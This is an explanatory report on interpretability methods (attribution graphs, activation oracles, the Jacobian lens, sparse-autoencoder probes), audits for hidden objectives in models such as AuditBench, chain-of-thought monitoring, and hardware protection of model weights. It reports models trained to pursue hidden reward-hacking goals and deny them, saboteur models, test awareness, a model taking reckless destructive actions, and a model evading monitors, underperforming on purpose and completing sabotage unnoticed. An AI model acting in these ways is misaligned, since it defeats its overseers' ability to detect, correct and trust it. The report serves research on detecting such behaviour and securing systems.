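Patching shows which places in a model matter, but not how one step of its computation leads to the next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out to draw those steps as a diagram, which they call an attribution graph.

They first train a stand-in for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. As in a sparse autoencoder, only a few of its features are active at a time, but it is trained to reproduce the MLPs' output rather than its own input. The researchers can therefore replace the MLPs with it and follow the model's calculation through features that often have a recognisable meaning.

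For a given prompt, the graph's nodes are the tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens, and error nodes that hold whatever the transcoder got wrong. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, a feature with activity 2 and a connection of weight 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next feature. These contributions add up because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, meaning that they record which earlier tokens the model drew on and treat this as given. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent, but the result may still have tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

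Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". This suggests that the model did not rely only on a memorised link between the two cities, although a more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active.

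A graph drawn from a stand-in is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and made Claude answer with other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce the capital of California.

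Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say the published examples are the successful cases. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is that the stand-in doesn't fully match the model. With the largest transcoder, the stand-in for an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easy ones. The error nodes close the gap completely for any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them. Another reason is that the attention patterns are fixed, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. When the test model completed the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National"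 had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affected the output through attention, which their method doesn't explain.

Attribution graphs would be more useful to an investigator after the blackout than to a tester before it, because the investigator would have the prompt on which the model went wrong. Anthropic released software with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that lets outsiders use the method on models whose weights are public. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work.

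### Models that describe activations in words

Graphs and feature lists take skill to read. A newer family of methods trains one language model to describe another's activations in plain English.

Karvonen and colleagues introduced one such method in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. It receives an activation and a question, such as what instructions the model was given, and writes an answer. Researchers train it on tasks whose answers they already know, such as guessing the text just before or after an activation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026), researchers took activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a model and used an oracle to judge whether the model believed it was in a test or in real use. They asked the question twice, swapping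 the order of the two options, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles give vague answers and sometimes make things up. Even a correct answer can mislead, because the oracle may have reconstructed the nearby text from the activation and answered from that, in which case the researcher could have learned as much by reading the prompt. A "no" is weak evidence that a concept is absent, because the oracle may be unable to put into words a concept that is present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents such blind spots for particular concepts.

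In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for known answers in the main stage of training. They used two copies of the model. The first turns an activation h into a short text z, and the second reconstructs the activation, as ĥ, from that text alone. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², the same reconstruction error as in a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in place of the list of features. The researchers score the reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

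In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which also showed that Claude had prepared an answer ending in 91 in advance and that this answer outweighed the tool's.

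They needed the check because the descriptions contain many false statements. For example, a description may name a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty. This happens because training rewards any description from which the second copy can rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true. The descriptions are readable mainly because both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote. The score is not a good guide to accuracy, since the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two smaller Claude models but did better on four of five tests of its descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

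These errors concern the prompt, so anyone can check them against the text. The more interesting claims, about what a model "believed", can't be checked this way, so their error rate is unknown. Researchers can partly test them by intervening on the model. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description of its activation to be about a mouse, converted the edited text back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

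### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method needs less compute and is harder to fool, but it returns only single words. It relies on a different property of an activation, namely what the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

They measure this by calculating how a tiny change in an activation halfway through the model would change the vectors at the end. The full table of these effects, one entry for each pair of numbers, is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for a thousand prompts and average the results:

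J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The average matters because the table for a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to mention a concept with the use it happens to make of it in that prompt. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then by the model's own output table, W_U:

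scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the results into probabilities, which rank the tokens. Once researchers have computed J_ℓ, a reading takes one extra multiplication per layer.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on the list in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activation pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two values and changed nothing else. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts like this one, swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

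Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the part of an activation that the lens can read. About 25 of the lens's directions are active at a time, and they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. To test whether the J-space matters more than its size suggests, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping only the remainder changed it on 28 per cent,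 and on 6 per cent when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is the best evidence in the paper because it compares two parts of the same vector.

The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude experiences anything, and their results about reading activations don't depend on the comparison with this theory. They invited outside comments, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026). The two note that the report changed during their exchanges with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Replication outside the company is at an early stage. An online guide, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model.

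The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so it shows "prompt injection" as two separate words. It might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and no one can interpret some of the readings from later layers.

The most serious obstacle to finding a hidden rule in the J-space is that much of a model's computation bypasses it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens did pick up words such as "secretly" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour reinforced often enough might become as automatic as writing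 Spanish, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch it.

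## What interpretability has and has not been shown to do

A direct way to test these methods is to plant a fault in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and not to admit it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score should measure. Four other teams then tried to work out what was wrong, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

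Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) reports that some of the four teams in the audit used interpretability tools productively. The tools can therefore help, but this doesn't show that the teams needed them. The audit also introduced a text-only method in which the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own answer, which can reveal things the model has learned not to say as an assistant. Four teams are too few to separate a tool's value from its users' skill, and people who already know the answer can't repeat the contest.

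AI agents can take the same test repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts and often fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to finding the objective. This is better evidence than the human contest, although Anthropic had developed the agent on the same model it used for the test. Also, a developer can search the training data, but a customer such as the grid company usually can't.

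### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried the easier task of detecting a concept the researchers had chosen in advance. In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help recognise harmful intent in a user's request. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.

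The training set had 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Smith and colleagues disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model ignore its rules. They also made decoys, which contain a harmful request but ask the model only to do something harmless with it, such as count its words. Another 3,850 prompts from other collections used jailbreaks and decoys that were not in the training set. The researchers expected the autoencoder to do well on these because a probe built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

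Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used the single best autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training set. Probes that combined between five and twenty features nearly matched the linear probe on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

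This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts, but by less than 0.003 on familiar ones. The lost information therefore mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers corrected this before training the final probes, so the autoencoders contributed some of the success of the linear probe that outperformed them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could uncover such flaws too. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they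 recall several promising results that disappeared once they had built a stronger method for comparison.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using the wrong features.

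These results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to monitor for a known concept, but weaker evidence about using them to search for an unknown one. The linear probe needed thousands of labelled examples, and nobody has labelled examples of a backdoor they haven't found. Smith and colleagues made a similar distinction when they gave fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority but still expected them to be useful for exploring failures that nobody can explain.

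### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench tests the search for unknown behaviour on many models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using either example conversations or invented documents about the model. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

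The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and gave the agent all the responses, without examining the internals of the model being studied. The agent's success rate was 58.0 per cent when the tool had the studied model continue raw text, 53.2 per cent when it had the model write user messages, and 51.6 per cent when it forced the first words of the model's reply.

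How much the interpretability tools helped depended on the training. The table shows the average change in the agent's success rate across five of these tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Copying evasive answers | up 6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Copying evasive answers | less than 1 point |
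| Invented documents | Also penalised for confessing | down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Also penalised for confessing | down 3.8 points |

A tool can lower the agent's success rate by giving it false leads. Steering the model towards honesty did worst, cutting the overall rate to 22.3 per cent because the steered models reported faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average. They helped with one model that was biased against AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts, but activation oracles raised them to 14 and two of the prompting tools to 15.

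The agent caused some of the failures. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder correctly identified features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed the clue, so interpretability could do better than AuditBench suggests. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant behaviours may leave traces that are unusually easy to read, so interpretability could do worse on faults that nobody planted.

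The earlier finding that interpretability tools were key is consistent with these results, because it came from a single model and AuditBench shows that a tool can help or hinder an audit depending on how the model was trained. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

### Audits before release

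*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. Three of the five models had learned to work against Anthropic, though not to hide it, and the other two were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. Bowman, who does the same job for real releases, read a selection and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual conversations was lost among thousands of others.

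This audit relied on behaviour, and Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model might behave well if it noticed it was being tested. Interpretability has been more useful for this problem. Testers can look for the pattern of activity that goes with recognising a test, suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on this in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering was more effective than more complex methods.

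Anthropic suppressed the pattern in Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing the model in April 2026, and deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier Claude models. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but still released the model. Such a result can help a company decide whether to release a model, but it can't settle the decision unless the company has decided beforehand how large an increase is too large.

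Anthropic regularly includes work of this kind in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An online summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists some of the features, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Someone reading only the transcript could not easily tell this from an honest mistake. Labelling the activity this way still depends on somebody's interpretation of the features, and the passage that reports the finding doesn't give an error rate for such interpretations.

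The Mythos 5 card also says that the model often recognised tests without mentioning it in writing. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, wrote about being in a test much more often than earlier models did. A fall in the number of such remarks could therefore mean that a model notices tests less often or only that it writes about them less often.

### Why the model's written reasoning is no substitute

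Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can check these steps for signs of bad intent. This takes fewer resources than decoding activations, and it can work well. On tasks at the limit of its ability, a model probably has to write down some intermediate results to use them later.

But nothing guarantees that the written steps include everything that matters. OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026). When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September 2026, it reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which reports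 a "substantial" decrease across most output lengths.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed assigned sabotage tasks unnoticed.

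Those findings come mostly from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. So the evidence shows that Astra can evade monitors, but not that it tends to. OpenAI still concluded that it needs ways to audit models besides reading their chain of thought.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. This gives the grid company little reassurance, because a model can apply a short rule such as "If this substation and this temperature appear, recommend more load" without writing anything down, just as Claude ignored the rigged calculation tool without mentioning it.

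Models may also write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI reportedly built Astra with looped transformers, which pass the same text through some layers several times, so more of the calculation can happen before the model writes a word. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI. He and other critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. A developer could still record such a model's activations, which is a reason to want interpretability but doesn't make the existing methods any more accurate.

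### How much to expect from the field

Dario Amodei published his essay in April 2025, a month after the DeepMind results. He argued that developers can't rule out deception by watching a model's behaviour, because a deceptive model would fake its behaviour. He said they need something like an MRI scan, a routine examination that would probably find a wide range of faults. He was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the tools might come too late. He wanted more researchers in the field, laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls to gain a year or two. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

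Anthropic now examines the inside of its models before release, which is part of what Amodei expected. Its published results are still far from the 2027 goal, and its researchers don't claim that even the Jacobian lens would be enough. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model that might contain a billion or more concepts.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind interpretability team, replied in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thought that it couldn't meet that standard any more than behavioural tests could. Autoencoders have errors, features overlap, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't easily show that there is none. He expected neither approach to be reliable enough for an AI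 far more intelligent than people, although he was less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

Nanda instead proposes a portfolio of methods in which interpretability adds evidence that the others don't provide. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of backdoors and an internal method misses half. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 10 per cent. If the internal method finds only backdoors that the behavioural tests also catch, the two together still miss 20 per cent. The value of a second method therefore depends on which faults it finds, and one with a middling detection rate could be worth funding.

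One commenter proposed a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts they address, and that a reconstruction can include things nobody has noticed.

The better objection to Nanda is that he is too confident in behavioural methods. They work well on experimental models, but companies train commercial models much harder to sound friendly and harmless, so a commercial model's output may be a worse guide to its inner workings. If so, AuditBench underrates interpretability. Astra's results also count against chain-of-thought monitoring, which Nanda had described as an easier gain. Another commenter had warned that they might.

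Nanda has since moved further from the original ambition. In December 2025 he described how his team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on tasks with measurable results and a clear link to safety. He told Wiblin, in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he had become "a big convert to probes". By Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious form of interpretability is probably dead.

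Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott question the approach itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They argue that if a paragraph could explain a large model, which takes up terabytes, engineers could presumably have built something much smaller. A short explanation must leave things out, and those will tend to be the unusual cases where the danger lies.

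Several interpretability results have weakened or failed under further testing. One method was meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the highlighted areas hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind spent months working out how its Chinchilla model did one task, but the explanation worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly.

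Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work top-down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and to strengthen or weaken those patterns directly. Results for tools of this kind are mixed. A linear probe beat the autoencoder in the DeepMind comparison, but steering for honesty did worst of all in AuditBench.

Their argument about length is less convincing as an objection to auditing. An auditor looking for a backdoor needs an accurate account of one small part of the model and some way of finding that part, not a paragraph that explains the whole model. The swap that made Claude answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" shows that researchers can sometimes get such an account. The article's description of the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent" was too harsh even in 2025. But finding the right part is still difficult, and a backdoor is the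 sort of unusual case that a summary leaves out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would spend less on the bottom-up approach but not end it. Nanda's team has shifted its work somewhat in that direction, while Anthropic continues to work on both levels.

### What would count as success

A government that wants to pay for results must specify which ones. IFP left that decision to whoever writes its target product profiles, and the evidence so far suggests three rather different answers.

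A detection rate is the easiest goal to judge. Referees plant backdoors in some models, mix in clean ones and count how many backdoors the auditors find. Money would fund large collections of test models, people skilled at hiding things in them, and independent referees. Auditors could win with any method, and on AuditBench clever prompts would work best. An agency that wants to support interpretability in particular would have to pay for improvement over the best behavioural audit.

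A test's performance on clean models matters because real backdoors are presumably rare. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a test catches 90 per cent of backdoors but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. Out of a thousand models, it will flag about 51, and on average about one of those will have a backdoor.

Small test sets also limit how much reliability a perfect score can demonstrate. A method that misses 5.2 per cent of backdoors still has about one chance in twenty of finding all 56 in a test set, since 0.948⁵⁶ ≈ 0.05. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. To support a detection rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, a method would have to find about 3,000 backdoors without a miss, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Those backdoors would also have to resemble the ones that attackers or accidents produce, which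 nobody can confirm in advance.

Another possible goal is to predict from a model's internals what it will do in situations nobody has tried, and then run it to check. The grid company could ask for forecasts of the model's advice during a storm that isn't in the company's records. The referees would compare these forecasts with those of people who had seen only the model's past behaviour, to see whether studying the internals helped. The DeepMind study was a small test of this kind, since it scored probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks. This goal favours probes, steering and other methods that take little compute, and it suits Nanda's programme of practical tasks. It gives poor protection against backdoors, though, because a forecaster who doesn't know about a trigger that appears once in a million inputs will still be right about all the others.

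A complete explanation would cover that case, because it would reveal any hidden rule. It is also the closest match to IFP's comparison with the Human Genome Project. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation should concern the model itself, trace causes through its mechanism, and make claims that an experiment could disprove. They also argue that researchers can define precisely how well an explanation fits a model. But a referee would also need to measure completeness, and the obvious measure, how well the explanation reconstructs the activations, misled researchers in the experiment with artificial features.

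This goal would need many years of funding for basic research, with shared maps of a few open models and access to larger ones. A prize would suit it poorly, because nobody can yet specify what the winner would have to submit. A prize for detecting planted behaviours could start now with the models that Sheshadri and colleagues have released, provided the organisers added models without planted behaviours and kept some new planted behaviours secret.

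## How chips and servers resist tampering

Auditors can vouch only for the weights they inspected, and anyone with access to the server can copy or change those weights afterwards. Most computer security is designed to stop network attackers and does much less against someone who can open the case, swap parts and spend weeks on the machine.

In the blackout example, that person was a contractor. It could also be the grid company, if the model's developer wanted the company to run the model in its own building without being able to copy it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, sort attackers by how much they will spend and whether they mind being caught. The contractor very much wants to avoid being caught, but an army doesn't mind. According to RAND, an American research institute, soldiers broke into data centres across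 Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held at gunpoint employees who resisted.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND used the example in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
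| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hackers and intelligence agencies, which can each run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The first draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, describes the attackers at the top level in more detail (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). They would have the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

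At SL4, RAND doesn't rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The weights stay on isolated machines, and requests and answers pass through simple special-purpose hardware that can't run other programs. Guards and electronic systems monitor every entrance, so that one or two people can't reach the machines without further approval. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near them. The company needs four layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other three fail. It also needs a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt with state hackers directly.

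Hardware must also limit how fast data can leave. RAND suggests that a protected site's yearly output should not exceed a fraction of the size of the weights, perhaps 5 per cent. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. A thief who captured all the output would need 20 years to collect the weights. But at roughly four bytes per token, the site could send only about 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps ten people to chat with the model at once. Some experts RAND consulted thought such limits were very useful and did little harm to legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and did severe harm. On these numbers, the limit suits a model in secret internal use much better than a public chatbot.

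Finally, SL4 calls for confidential computing that meets three conditions. The protected area must withstand physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside that area and never leave it. The area may run only audited code that outputs nothing but the model's answers. According to RAND, confidential computing on GPUs did not meet the first condition in 2024.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher ones. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

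AI companies don't publish their security levels. In June 2025 IFP wrote that no AI training data centre had reached SL4 in practice. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few had begun work on SL4.

### From a key in the chip to a signed statement

Suppose the developer will send the grid company encrypted weights, but will release the key only to a server it can trust remotely. That trust depends on a series of protections, each of which relies on the one before.

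The chain starts with a private key that the maker fixes in each chip, for instance by permanently altering tiny fuses in the silicon. The maker issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public one. This assumes that nobody else has the private key, so the developer has to trust the maker not to keep a copy. The developer also has to trust that nobody can extract the key from the chip in a laboratory, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper. A buyer also can't easily tell whether the maker built the chip as designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open research problem.

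In secure boot, a chip starts by running a small program stored permanently inside it. That program checks the signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid, and the process repeats until the whole system is running. This works only if nobody can replace the first program or the public key used to check signatures. The signed programs must also be sound, because a signature shows who approved a program, not whether it has bugs. This is one reason to want machine-checked proofs that start-up code is correct. An attacker may also try to load an old version with a known flaw, since its signature is still valid, so the chip must keep track of versions and block older ones.

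The processor then encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key it generates at startup. Someone who taps the wiring should see only scrambled data. This assumes that secure boot loaded trustworthy software, because malicious software could leak the key or turn encryption off. The processor also needs a separate check to detect changes to the data, because encryption only hides it.

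Confidential computing adds access rules inside the machine. The processor sets aside a protected area, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and blocks every other program from reading it, including the operating system, which normally controls the machine. Anthropic describes two uses for it when a model is serving customers: hiding the customers' text and hiding the model's weights. The access rules give little protection if memory encryption fails, because an attacker could then bypass the processor and read the data directly.

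Attestation lets the developer check remotely, through an exchange with the server, that all these protections are in place.

1. **Challenge.** The developer sends a random number r that it has never used before.
2. **Measurement.** As the server started, it computed a running fingerprint of every program it loaded: m_new = H(m_old ‖ program). H is a function that turns any file into a short number, ‖ means "joined to", and changing a single character of a program changes the result completely. The final value, m, therefore covers all the programs and the order in which they ran.
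3. **Signature.** The protected area creates a fresh public key k, and the chip signs r ‖ m ‖ k with its private key.
4. **Check.** The developer checks the maker's certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares m with a list of approved values. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights with k, so that only the protected area can read it.

Without r, the grid company could record an accurate answer, change the software and resend the old answer. Without k, it could let the server send an accurate answer and then intercept the key.

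Keeping the list of approved values up to date is tedious because every software update changes m. In a survey that VentureBeat cites, 84 per cent of respondents had trouble validating attestations.

The exchange is secure only if the chip's private key stays secret, because everything else in it is arithmetic that any computer can do. Someone who extracts the key can produce an attestation for a machine with no protection, and that attestation will pass all the developer's checks.

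### Seals, meshes and fingerprints

Physical protection is meant to stop attackers from extracting that key. O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof only relative to the abilities and budgets of the relevant attackers, so the same device might be tamper-proof against the contractor but only tamper-resistant against an intelligence agency.

A seal is the cheapest defense against tampering. It might be a numbered sticker, or a coating that nobody can remove and replace without leaving marks. It works if someone inspects it and the culprit has something to lose, so it could deter the contractor. It would not stop soldiers, and the weights may already have been stolen by the time an inspector sees that the seal is broken.

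Makers of small security devices wrap them in a mesh of fine conductive tracks. Drilling or cutting through the mesh breaks a track or changes its electrical properties. A circuit inside constantly measures these properties and, if they change, erases the secret keys. It doesn't have to erase an AI model's weights as well, because encrypted weights are useless without their key. Erasing a typical 32-byte key is almost instant, whereas overwriting a terabyte of weights could take minutes.

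O'Gara and colleagues list more destructive responses to tampering, such as blowing fuses, releasing acid onto the silicon or igniting a thin reactive layer that destroys the chip. They also mention using radio to spot intruders. A transmitter fills the enclosure with radio waves, and a receiver detects changes in how they reflect.

A mesh needs electricity to detect tampering, so an attacker could wait until the power is off. Designers can add a battery, but it has to last through shipping and storage, and the device must treat a dead battery as an attack.

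A fingerprint derived from the enclosure avoids this problem. Every mesh leaves the factory slightly different, and a circuit can turn the differences into a key. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function. The key doesn't exist while the power is off. When the device starts, the circuit measures the enclosure and computes the key again. If somebody has drilled a hole since the last time, the result is wrong and the data stay encrypted. Once it has the key, the circuit monitors the enclosure for intrusion, as it would with an ordinary mesh.

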